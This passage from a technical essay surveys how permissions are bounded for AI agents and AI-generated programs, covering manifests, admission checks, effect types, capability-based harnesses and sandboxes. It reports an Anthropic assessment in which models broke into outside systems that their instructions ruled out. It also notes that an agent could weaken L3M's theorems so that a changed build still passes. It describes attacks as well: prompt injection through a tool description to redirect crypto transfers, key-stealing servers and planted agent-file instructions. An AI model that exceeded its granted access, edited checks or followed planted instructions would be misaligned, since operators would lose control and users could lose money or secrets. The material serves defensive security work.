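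*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of manifests written by a language model. The team worked with servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers are programs that give AI agents tools for tasks such as reading files or fetching web pages. A server on someone's own computer usually runs with all of that person's access rights. The team took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and obtained usable copies of 296.

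OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and drafted a manifest, choosing permissions from a fixed list and giving a reason for each choice. It did this five times per server. The larger GPT-5, which could also consult the code, then merged the five drafts into one manifest. The most common permissions were outgoing network access (83.1% of the manifests), reading environment variables (79.6%) and reading files (74.1%). Programs often find their settings and passwords in environment variables.

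The team also repeated the process with Android's list of permissions. With this list, the models chose permissions such as reading text messages for a few servers that control a phone attached to the computer. On the computer itself, those servers need permission to run commands. Some of a model's errors therefore depend on the list it has to choose from. Both rounds cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

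Bühler and colleagues then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether they were correct and complete. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never answered. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decided replies. With so few replies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, and even that assumes that the developers who answered were typical. The objections were that manifests granted too many permissions. For example, one manifest allowed a server to read files, but a developer pointed out that the server only ever contacted web services.

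No developer reported a missing permission, so the paper gives a recall of 100% for this part. A second comparison suggests that figure may be too high. Two members of the team each read the code of 24 of the same 96 servers, 48 in all, and wrote manifests by hand, spending about 20 minutes on each. With 17 possible permissions per server (the paper's list has 18, but its count uses 17), there were 816 yes-or-no entries to compare. The models' manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 entries (96.4%), omitted 23 permissions that the humans had included, and added 6 that the humans had not. Developers who were asked to approve a finished list had not mentioned these omissions. Only one person read each server's code, so the study does not show how often two careful readers would disagree.

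The paper reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96 for this comparison, which do not fit its counts. Let t be the number of permissions that both the models and the humans listed. Then

precision = t / (t + 6) and recall = t / (t + 23),

and recall is lower than precision whatever t is. Swapping the two reported figures does not help, because a precision of 0.96 requires t to be about 144 and a recall of 0.94 requires about 360. Averaging over servers instead of pooling the entries could give different values, but the paper does not say that it did this, and it does not give t.

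The 296 servers allow a rough estimate, since their four most common permissions alone average almost three per manifest. If the 48 manifests also had three entries each, or 144 in total, t would be 138, precision would be 0.96 and recall only 0.86. The humans would have listed 161 permissions, so empty manifests would agree with them on 655 of the 816 entries, or 80%. Accuracy looks high here mostly because both sides leave out most permissions. Only 28 of the 48 manifests were identical to the human versions.

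The models therefore omitted permissions almost four times as often as they added them. The merging step may be part of the reason, because removing doubtful permissions will sometimes remove a necessary one. When developers accepted a manifest, the drafts had typically contained the same permissions or more, and the merge had removed the extras. Omitting a permission is better for security than adding one, but a user whose server stops working may respond by granting it every permission.

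### What the AgentBound manifests stopped

AgentBound enforces a manifest by running the server in a container isolated from the rest of the machine. When the server starts, the user narrows each general permission to particular folders or web addresses. Bühler and colleagues first tried this on a server they had written to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it away. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and under the full restrictions it could not read the key.

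In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to cross the boundary. In one of them, an altered map server assembled a different internet address from a list of numbers, so the address never appeared as text in the code. The connection failed because the user had allowed only Google's map service. A general permission for "outgoing network access" would have let it through.

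Attacks that stayed inside the boundary succeeded. In one, the description of a time-telling server contained instructions for the agent's language model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Both servers did only what their manifests allowed. Another attack inserted commands into a query to a database that the server needed for its job. The enforcement's nine successes show that it worked on the attacks the team tried, but not how many real attacks would cross a boundary. They are also weak evidence about generated manifests, since the team wrote the manifests for its own server and for ten of the other 14 by hand.

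The protection added little delay. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, depending on the server and the computer. After that, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine.

### Who should write the manifest

When a language model writes both a program and its manifest, their agreement is little evidence that the permissions are right. If the model misunderstood the task, it may have made the same mistake in both. If it is hostile, it can request the permission its hidden code needs and give a plausible reason. The person who asked for the program may not know enough to object. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an AI agent has no developer to set its access policy, only a user who may know nothing about security.

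A conventional tool can derive the permissions instead. AWS (2025) released a free one, IAM Policy Autopilot, which programming assistants such as Claude Code can call. It uses static analysis, so the same code always produces the same policy. AWS designed it to prioritize working programs over minimal permissions. In AWS's demonstration, an assistant writes a function that uploads files to a single storage location, and the tool proposes permission to upload to any location. It also adds encryption permissions whether or not the function will use them.

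The policy then goes back to the assistant, which can change it. In the demonstration, the assistant narrows the upload permission to the one location the function uses, but widens the permission to write logs from one region of one account to any region and any account. AWS tells users to review the assistant's changes but does not comment on this one. To keep the benefit of an independent tool, an operator should compare the final policy with the tool's original output, or rerun the tool after the assistant has finished.

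Even a perfect static analysis tool would find only the permissions the code uses. If the code secretly copies the customer list to a stranger's server, the tool would include permission to use the network. To find out whether the task needs that permission, someone has to try the task without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the files that contain instructions for programming agents working on a project. An attacker can hide a request in such a file, for example to upload an archive before starting work.

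Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions the file requests, and then once more for each permission with that one removed, so n permissions take n + 1 runs. It calls a permission unnecessary if three conditions hold:

- The result passes its tests with every permission in place.
- The result still passes with this permission removed.
- Removing the permission really did reduce what the agent could reach.

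Permissions can overlap, so taking away the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. A failed run after removing a permission does not prove that the agent needed it, since the agent may have failed for some other reason. An operator also cannot always remove every permission that is unnecessary on its own. If an agent has two editing tools, it can do without either one but perhaps not without both.

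The tests must come from somewhere other than the text that requests the permissions. Otherwise an attacker could write that a successful result includes an upload, and the upload would pass as necessary. Likewise, a model that writes a program's code, manifest and tests can justify any permission by writing a test that requires it.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. The evaluation used the same small task for every file, renaming a function. Because this requires little more than editing the project, an unneeded permission is easy to spot. The refund program would be harder to test this way, because each run would need a simulated payment company and enough realistic orders to run the rarely used parts of the code.

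For the refund program, the model could reasonably propose a manifest and a separate tool could compare it with the code. Permissions that appear in the manifest but not in the code can be removed, unless the tool is likely to have missed a call. The operator's tests can then check whether the program needs the remaining ones. These steps won't produce the €50 limit. Static analysis would find whatever figure the model wrote into the program, perhaps €100, and a recording of a quiet week might show no refund above €38. The shop's owner has to choose the limit, because it depends on how much money the shop can afford to lose.

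## Checking a program before it runs

To hold the refund program to the grant the operator has settled, an admission check examines the program before it runs and either admits or refuses it. Refusing the program at this stage leaves nothing to undo, because it has not yet paid anyone.

A check before the program runs can easily compare the file's hash with the one in the manifest, or list the functions the code mentions by name. It can't answer questions that depend on later events. For example, whether a €30 refund next Tuesday will take an order past its €50 limit depends on what the shop has paid out by then.

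### Rice's theorem

The operator would most like to know whether the program will ever do something the grant forbids. Write E(p, x) for the list of effects that program p has when it receives input x. The operator wants to know whether

every effect in E(p, x) belongs to G, for every input x.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to the effects of AI systems.

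For any program q, we can build a refund program that runs q with its effects disabled and then pays a customer €4,500. This program breaks the €50 limit exactly when q finishes. A check that gave the right answer for every such program could therefore be used to determine whether any given q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so no such check exists.

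The theorem still allows a check to be right about nearly all the programs people actually write, and to reject any program it cannot decide. McCann points out that any approximation must miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or both. False alarms are the safer error for an operator, because a check that only raises false alarms never admits a forbidden program. When it rejects a harmless one, the operator can ask the model for another version.

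The host, the machine that will run the program, can work within the theorem in several ways. It can accept only programs in a language too limited to express the hard cases. It can approximate the answer, erring toward rejection, or require the producer to prove that the program is safe. It can also postpone the decision until the program runs. McCann favors having programs describe each intended effect as data, so that a fixed component decides only whether that one request is allowed, which is easy however complicated the program is.

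### Proofs, models and simulated runs

Proof-carrying code leaves the hard work to the producer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed it so that an operating system kernel could safely run machine code from a stranger. It has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as which memory addresses a program may read.
2. The producer runs a tool over the compiled program that outputs a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
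3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The host works out the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
5. If so, the host runs the program at full speed, with no checks during the run.

Suppose a program adds up 1,000 numbers stored at addresses 4,000 to 4,999, reading address 4,000 + i on each pass through a loop. The formula is

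for every i, if 0 ≤ i < 1,000, then 4,000 ≤ 4,000 + i < 5,000.

This is easy to prove, and once it is proved, the processor no longer has to compare each address with a base and a bound. If the loop ran one pass too many, i would reach 1,000, the formula would require 5,000 < 5,000, and no proof would exist. Altering the program after the producer has proved it safe doesn't help an attacker either, because the host derives the formula from the altered code, and the old proof works only if the altered program is also safe.

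The host has to trust its own policy, the tool that generates the formula and the proof checker, but not the producer, the compiler or whatever found the proof. This suits generated programs well, since a language model can write the proof and the host only has to check it. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one can be very hard, and for some safe programs no proof exists in the host's system of logic. The host refuses those programs, so this method is still subject to the limit set by Rice's theorem.

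People also have to be able to write the policy in logic. This is easy for rules about memory addresses, but to prove that a program refunds only late deliveries, someone would first have to define a late delivery formally.

Model-carrying code requires less of the producer. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) proposed that untrusted code come with a short model of its security-relevant behavior. The method describes behavior through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (Roitzsch, 2008, *Model-Carrying Code*, slides about the 2003 paper). The user's policy is a state machine that recognizes forbidden sequences of calls, such as reading the customer list and then opening a network connection.

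Let L(A) be the sequences of calls that the model A allows and L(B) the sequences that the policy B forbids. The host checks that

L(A) ∩ L(B) = ∅,

meaning that no sequence belongs to both. For simple state machines a computer can always settle this by stepping through both at once. If the model has six states and the policy three, there are at most 18 combinations to examine. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the check concerns the model and not the program.

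A program can behave differently from its model. *Model-carrying code (MCC)* (Sekar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier version of the method that lets users adjust their policy when it conflicts with a program they want, and then monitors the program as it runs. If a model leaves out a network connection, the program passes the admission check, and the monitor has to stop the connection. The host therefore has to trust both the monitor and the tool that compares the model with the policy. The check adds early warning when an accurately modeled program needs something that conflicts with the policy.

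To check a program, the Linux kernel needs only the program itself from the producer. Its eBPF feature lets users load small programs into a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic, and a verifier examines each one first. *eBPF verifier*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes two steps. The verifier first maps the jumps between instructions and rejects programs with loops or with instructions that can never run. Newer kernels accept loops if the verifier can establish that they end. The verifier then starts at the first instruction and simulates every possible path, tracking what kind of value each register holds.

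When the program starts, register R1 holds a pointer, the memory address of the program's input. If an instruction copies R1 into R2, R2 also holds a valid pointer, and the program may read memory through it. If the instruction instead stores R1 + R1 in R2, the verifier classifies R2 as a plain number, because the sum of two addresses is not a meaningful address. It then rejects the program if a later instruction reads memory through R2.

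A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, so the verifier has to limit how much it simulates and therefore rejects some harmless programs as too complicated. The verifier is also part of the trusted base, so a bug in it can let a bad program into the most privileged part of the machine.

### Effect types

Many programming languages already have a check that every program must pass before it runs. A type checker makes sure, for example, that a function that expects an order never receives a date. In most languages a function's type does not show whether the function also writes files or sends messages. An effect type does. Here are ten lines in Lean, a language with types of this kind:

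```lean
structure RefundCap where
  private mk ::              -- only this module can create one
  merchant : Nat             -- the shop whose orders it covers
class RefundEffects (m : Type → Type) where
  request : RefundCap → Order → Cents → m Receipt
def refundLate [Monad m] [RefundEffects m]
    (cap : RefundCap) (o : Order) : m (Option Receipt) :=
  if o.daysLate > 7
  then some <$> RefundEffects.request cap o (min o.price 5000)
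  else pure none
```

The function `refundLate` requests a refund if an order arrived more than seven days late. `m` stands for whatever environment will run the function. The function can use only the abilities of that environment that are listed in the square brackets. `Monad m` means the environment can carry out steps in order, and `RefundEffects m` means it can request refunds.

If a language model added a line that writes a file, the type checker would reject the function, because nothing in its type provides file access. The model could add file access to the type, but a reader could see that change without reading the function's body. The function also needs a `RefundCap`, a capability that it must be given, because `private` prevents it from creating one.

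The type does not limit the amount. The 5,000 cents are in the body, and a version that requested €100 or refunded the same order every hour would have the same type. Whatever carries out the requests still has to check each amount and keep the running total.

### L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an entire agent system that a team at Amazon built on effect types. Its harness, the software that turns a model's requests into effects, is written in Lean 4. Lean also checks mathematical proofs, so one type checker covers the harness, the theorems about it and any programs that agents write to extend it.

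When an agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each kind of authority in its grant. The file token specifies the directories the agent may use, and the network token specifies the hosts it may contact. Every operation on files, the network, processes or the version-control system Git takes a token as an argument. Like AgenticOS, L3M leaves out the tools that an agent has no authority to use. The component that makes the system call checks the token's scope again, because some facts can be known only then, such as whether a file name inside the permitted directory is really a link to somewhere outside it.

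Agents can write programs and add them to their own tools. An agent that keeps opening every file in a project to count the "TODO" comments can write a program to do the counting. L3M loads the program the next time the agent starts, if it passes three gates:

- **Seal:** The file must contain a single expression built from permitted parts. It cannot create tokens, use Lean's unsafe features or add axioms. L3M checks the file's form before Lean processes it fully, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
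- **Type:** The program must have the type of a tool program. It has access to at most eleven classes of effects, and can use only those it declares.
- **Surface:** The declared effects must be among those that L3M allows for programs, and the agent must already hold tokens that cover them.

The type serves as a manifest, because the program can take only the actions its type lists. The counting program's type lists only file reading, and the program runs without review. It cannot upload what it reads, because a program of that type cannot include a network request.

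Agents can also create child agents. A grant in L3M is a record with an entry for each kind of authority, and an operation called `restrict` takes the narrower of two values in every entry. If P is the parent's grant and R the role proposed for the child, the theorem `grant_restrict_le` states that

P ∩ R ≤ P

for every P and R. The mathematics is trivial. The theorem is useful because it concerns the code that L3M actually runs, so if a programmer later changed `restrict` and broke this property, the harness would no longer build. When an agent asks to create a child with more authority than it has, L3M refuses the request outright.

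An agent's descendants can have access beyond its original grant, as a counterexample in the project shows, because a child also receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Eisenach and colleagues proved that each descendant's access stays within the original grant plus the branches and mail access of its ancestors. This theorem stops applying if a human later issues a new grant. A similar theorem covers budgets, which L3M measures in model calls. If a parent with 100 calls left lends 40 to one child and 30 to another, it keeps at most 30. That proof covers a single round of lending, not a whole run with repayments and new loans.

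L3M's trusted base includes the person who writes the first grant, Lean's kernel and compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, Git and several other programs, and the company that provides the model. No theorem covers the whole system. There is no proof that the build process prevents programs from forging tokens, although it does, or that a malicious Lean file cannot affect the machine while L3M is loading it. Even if everything works, an agent allowed to read a password and publish a file can publish the password.

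Eisenach and colleagues measured the overhead of these limits on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a container and automatic tests grade the result. Each setup used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts per task. The call and token counts below are averages over successful attempts.

| Setup | Solved within three attempts | Model calls | Tokens, millions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
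| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

A shell lets an agent run arbitrary commands, so its effects are hard to bound. Without it, L3M offers only tools whose effects it can undo or whose reach a token limits. Eisenach and colleagues emphasize that these tools achieved about two thirds of what the shell did. By individual attempts the result looks worse, with successes falling from 34 to 18, or by nearly half. The agent-written programs added 2.7 percentage points, which is one task out of 37. (The 41.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of 37 but does match 15 out of 36, so one task may be missing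 from that row.)

L3M also trailed Claude Code when both had a shell. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to a harness they had not yet tuned. They also kept only tasks that a public Claude Code run had finished in a median of an hour or less, which may have favored Claude Code. Having a second model review the shell commands nearly doubled the number of model calls and made no clear difference to success. None of the setups faced an attacker, so the test measures how much the limits hinder ordinary work but not how well they withstand attacks.

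### Two other approaches

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a similar method in Haskell, another language whose types show effects. In its system, ELBA, a developer specifies the type of program they want and a language model writes it. If the type checker rejects the program, the model receives the error and tries again. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. On 100 tasks, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no invented details, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

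The main theorem covers any property that the language guarantees for every program that passes its type checker. Such a property also holds for programs that call language models for more code, provided that all the new code passes the same checker. A developer can therefore reuse existing security libraries.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in messages and web pages. All four models resisted every standard attack even without a policy, so the standard test could not show whether the policy helped. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's text. Each model had 735 runs (21 tasks × 5 attacks × 7 repetitions).

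| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policy stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. The admission check was only partly responsible for this protection. In this test, the type checker only ensured that programs acted through a library that tracks where data comes from, and the library did its own checks while they ran. With policies on and no attack, ELBA still completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, an earlier defense that also tracks data.

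Many agent extensions exist only as a mixture of instructions, scripts and settings that no type checker can process. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, analyzes these extensions, called skills, with a tool named SkillFortify. It assigns each skill a level of access to eight resources, such as files, the network and the shell. The levels are none, read, write and admin, in increasing order. A web address in the text implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. SkillFortify then checks that

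inferred(r) ≤ declared(r) for each resource r.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill which passes will not exceed its declared access, but only for behavior that SkillFortify's model covers. This excludes a lot, because SkillFortify considers only the operations it can extract from the text. If a skill assembles a command from fragments while it runs, the theorem does not apply. Also, under Bhardwaj's rules, a command that starts a second program raises only the shell level, even though the second program may use the network, so the skill can have more authority than its access level indicates.

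On a benchmark of 540 skills that Bhardwaj generated, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. It scanned all 540 in 0.29 seconds. These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because a catalog of known suspicious patterns was enough to catch all 250. Bhardwaj had expected an additional analysis of information flow to catch more, but reports that it added nothing. The harmless skills were also easy to classify, because Bhardwaj generated them to contain nothing suspicious, while real harmless skills often run commands and use the network for good reasons.

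### Programs that write programs

A generated program can pass an admission check and then generate another program. Suppose the refund program gets code from a language model to handle today's complaints, then runs that code. The check can examine both steps but not the new code, which does not exist yet. In many languages, a program can run the new code by calling a built-in function, often named `eval`, that runs any text as code. The check must either assume that `eval` could do anything or admit whatever the model writes later.

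Singularity's sealed processes avoided this by making new code start as a separate process with its own manifest. McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, builds a similar rule into a programming language for AI workflows. Programs can freely create, edit and compare other programs as data, since data has no effects. Turning the data into a running program counts as an effect, like sending a message, and needs permission. If f is the new program, C(f) the capabilities it requires and σ the capabilities of the program that wants to run it, the system starts f only if f complies with the operator's policy and

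C(f) ⊆ σ.

If f runs with only the capabilities in C(f) and later generates a program g, the same rule gives C(g) ⊆ C(f) ⊆ σ. No program in a chain of generated programs has a capability that the original lacked, however long the chain grows.

The system can inspect f because f is structured data, not an arbitrary string. It can list the capabilities and language models that f uses, count its steps and estimate its cost, but it cannot predict everything f will do. McCann calls this "the strongest decidable analysis available", which is an overstatement, because type checkers and proof checkers also establish facts about a program's behavior, by rejecting programs they cannot verify.

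McCann also proves that no sequence of operations on program data can start a program without permission. The proof is short because the design assumes that the language has no `eval` and that every effect passes through the same control point. It shows that the design is consistent, but it doesn't show that the running system meets those assumptions.

ELBA solves the problem with types. A generated program can call a model for more code, but the new code must fit the type expected where the call appears. If a program may only search DBLP and write trusted entries, any program generated by such a call has the same restriction or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues prove this for any depth of nesting by showing that if it holds for n levels, it also holds for n + 1.

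Like sealed processes, a rule about code generation does not cover interpreters. Effect types limit the harm because an interpreter can request only the effects in its own type, whatever instructions it reads.

### Proofs for code that keeps changing

A model may rewrite the refund program every week. Proof-carrying code needs a new proof for each version, but with ELBA the theorem stays the same and only the type check has to run again. On AgentDojo, type errors caused an average of 0.13 retries per run, and the retries took 3.4% of the running time. In 7 of 2,688 runs, the model never produced a program that passed.

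In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small language for agents in which every value carries a label that records whether it is secret or comes from an untrusted source. They proved in Lean that the language keeps labeled data from influencing what it shouldn't, apart from explicit exceptions and what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those that generate and run code, so no program needs a separate proof. The proofs apply to the interpreter itself, which is also the harness that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

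In all of these systems, people or models can rewrite the agent's programs as often as they like. A change to the harness may require new proofs, and the tools that check those proofs remain in the trusted base. An error in Lean's kernel, for example, could undermine every guarantee that depends on it. Trusting one fixed checker is still better than trusting each generated program separately, because experts can examine the checker for years.

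Errors are more likely where the checked part of a system meets the rest. Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL, which tracks secret data inside its own interpreter. An ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter tries again whenever the policy blocks an attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit (a yes or no). Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but because nothing tracks the loop, an attacker can keep repeating the process until they have the whole secret.

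Theorems also protect a harness only while their statements stay fixed. Eisenach and colleagues note that if an agent changes L3M's code in a way that breaks a theorem, the harness no longer builds, but it does build if the agent also changes the theorem to match. An agent asked to make L3M faster could weaken the statement that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's, and the build would succeed. They therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the theorems and the assumptions behind them.

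## Holding a running program to its grant

Runtime enforcement checks each action while the program runs. It can use facts that aren't available at admission, such as the amount already refunded on an order, and it can catch violations that the admission check missed.

There are two basic designs. An operator can let the program attempt anything an ordinary program can, and have a filter refuse whatever the grant doesn't allow. Or the operator can start the program with no way to act on the outside world except through the references it receives.

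### One file write and one network request

Suppose the refund program adds a line to its log and then looks up an order's past refunds on the payment company's server. Its grant allows both.

With a filter, the program calls the kernel to open `/shop/refund-log`. It could have passed any other name, so the kernel has to follow any links, identify the file and check it against the grant. If the program requested only to add entries, the write goes ahead. For the lookup, the program calls the kernel to connect to a numeric internet address, which the filter can compare with a list. But the grant allows only GET requests under one path, and encryption hides both the method and the path from the kernel. To enforce this restriction, the operator needs a proxy, a separate program that decrypts each request and forwards it only if the grant allows it.

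With references, the program starts with two objects. One offers a single function, `append(text)`, and the other offers `pastRefunds(order)`. When the program calls either function, a component outside the program writes the line or sends the web request, then returns the result. The program has no function that accepts a file name or a web address, so it can't even ask for the customer list. (An ordinary Linux file handle would be a looser reference, because a program can usually switch off a handle's append mode and then overwrite old entries.)

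A filter has to cover every route to a resource. Linux's `io_uring` interface, for instance, lets a program read and write files without the usual system calls, so a filter that checks only those calls misses these reads and writes. Forgetting to pass the program a reference is a safer mistake, because it only takes a right away from the program. The main drawback of references is compatibility, since most existing programs open files by name. This matters less for generated programs, because a model can write code that uses whatever functions the operator describes to it.

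Varda, Pai and Gupta make a similar argument about web requests in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, written for Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world. They point out that a proxy has to work out the full meaning of each request, including its headers and parameters, before it can safely allow the request. It is easier to write a small function that performs only the permitted operation.

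### Six kinds of sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that confines a running program. Most working systems combine several kinds.

A system-call filter, such as Linux's `seccomp`, runs inside the kernel each time the program makes a system call. It receives the call's number and the numeric values of its arguments. When the program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. The filter can forbid all network connections, but it can't tell whether the program is opening the refund log or the customer list.

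A container is a group of ordinary processes that Linux gives a separate view of files, other processes and the network. If the operator includes only the refund log in that view, the processes cannot open any other file by name. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a single kernel bug can let a program escape its container.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the program its own kernel on a simulated computer. A program that takes over this kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation. According to VentureBeat, Amazon's Firecracker popularized microVMs in 2018, and Docker now uses them to give each AI agent a private environment where it can install packages. The hypervisor handles disk blocks and network packets, so something else has to enforce limits on individual files or requests.

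Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, comes closest to the shell command `cat < foo.txt`. A program opens what it needs and then enters a mode it can't leave. From then on, the kernel blocks system calls that use global names, such as a full file path or a network address. The program can use only the handles it already holds and any that other programs send it. Each handle has its own list of rights.

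WebAssembly is an instruction format whose programs can't make system calls. The software that runs them, called the runtime, supplies the only functions they can call and keeps their memory accesses within set bounds. WASI is a standard set of such functions for files, clocks and network connections. The operator chooses which directories these functions can reach.

A language isolate is a separate instance of a language engine inside an ordinary process. Cloudflare uses V8, the JavaScript engine from Google's Chrome. JavaScript has no built-in function for opening a file or a connection, so a program in an isolate can open one only through functions its host adds. As in Singularity, software keeps the programs apart.

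| Sandbox | Trusted base | Start-up cost | Finest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Host kernel and the filter's rules | Loading the filter, with no new environment to start | Kind of call and its numeric arguments |
| Container | Host kernel and container software | Hundreds of milliseconds, according to Cloudflare | One file, read-only or writable; a list of network addresses |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, processor | Starting a second kernel; slower than an isolate, according to VentureBeat | One virtual disk or network card |
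| Capsicum | FreeBSD kernel | One system call in a program already running | One open file, with separate rights to read, write and so on |
| WebAssembly with WASI | Runtime, supplied functions, host kernel | Loading the program, and compiling it unless the host did so earlier | One function, with any check the host writes into it |
| Language isolate | Language engine, supplied functions, host kernel | A few milliseconds, according to Cloudflare | One function, with any check the host writes into it |

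The performance figures for isolates come from Cloudflare, which sells them. Varda and colleagues claim that an isolate starts about 100 times faster than a typical container and uses 10 to 100 times less memory. AgentBound's containers added 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start. If an isolate takes 4 milliseconds, it is about 22 to 108 times faster, which puts the claim of 100 near the top of the range.

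These delays would matter to a service that starts a new program for every user request, but not to the refund program, which pays out on at most 40 orders a day. If containers are too slow for such a service, its operator may reuse one container for several tasks. Varda and colleagues warn that this weakens the isolation between the tasks.

Varda and colleagues acknowledge that isolates also have a security disadvantage. Security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, and a child program on Cloudflare often runs in the same thread as the program that started it. Cloudflare says that it installs V8's security patches within hours, adds a second sandbox around the first and moves suspicious customers' code away from everyone else's. An operator who uses isolates has to trust Cloudflare to maintain these protections.

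### Dynamic Workers

A program on Cloudflare's platform is called a Worker. On March 24, 2026, the company opened a feature to all paying customers that lets one Worker start others from code it receives while running, as announced in Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026). AI-written code is the main intended use. The parent Worker passes the child a set of references, which Cloudflare calls bindings. For the refund program, the parent could contain this:

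```js
const child = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-14",
  mainModule: "refund.js",
  modules: { "refund.js": generatedCode },
  env: {
    LOG: ctx.exports.RefundLog({ props: { merchant: 417 } }),
    REFUNDS: ctx.exports.RefundLookup({ props: { merchant: 417 } }),
  },
  globalOutbound: null,                  // no network access
  limits: { cpuMs: 50, subRequests: 20 },
});
```

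The operator writes `RefundLog` and `RefundLookup`, which run in the parent. When the child calls `env.REFUNDS.pastRefunds(order)`, the parent adds the merchant's number and carries out the call. The child never receives the values in `props`, so it can't change 417 to another merchant. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* documentation, bindings are capabilities because a program can't forge them.

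The operator's code is now part of the trusted base. If `RefundLookup` pastes the order number into a web address without checking it, the program can pass `../payouts` as an order number and read a different part of the payment company's records.

The field `globalOutbound` controls the two general functions for reaching the network, `fetch()` and `connect()`. If the parent sets it to `null`, both fail. If the parent supplies a binding, every request goes through it, and the binding can inspect, change or refuse the request. If the parent leaves the field out, the child inherits the parent's network access, which Cloudflare says usually means the whole public internet.

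This default violates the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. A programmer who forgets to set the field gets a child that works normally but can send the shop's complaints to any address. Several of Cloudflare's own examples omit the field, including one that runs workflows written by a platform's customers. That omission may be deliberate, since such workflows often need the internet, but a reader who copies the example to run AI-written code gives that code open network access too. An operator can guard against this by starting every child through one function that sets the field to `null` unless the caller names a binding.

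Other systems give the same value a different meaning. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that change their own tools over time. Each action must pass several checks, including a capability, a ceiling for the task, a policy or a person's approval, and a budget. In the ceiling's list of permitted outside effects, `null` or a missing field adds no restriction, and an empty list forbids everything. In an older version of the format, an empty list also meant "no restriction". A programmer or model that has learned one system's convention can easily get the other's wrong, though the mistake does less harm in Agent libOS than on Cloudflare because the other checks still apply.

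Instructions can also describe a boundary that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although their instructions ruled out any access. Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents. To check for such gaps, an operator can first run a harmless program that tries to make a forbidden connection, and start the generated program only if the attempt fails.

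In Dynamic Workers, a parent can start a child under an identifier, and Cloudflare may save time by reusing the running copy whenever the parent asks for that identifier again. If an operator tightens the grant by removing a binding but keeps the identifier, the old copy may continue with the old bindings. Cloudflare tells customers to use a new identifier after any change and suggests computing it from a hash of the code and its configuration. The hash ties the grant to exact code, as the identity field does in a manifest.

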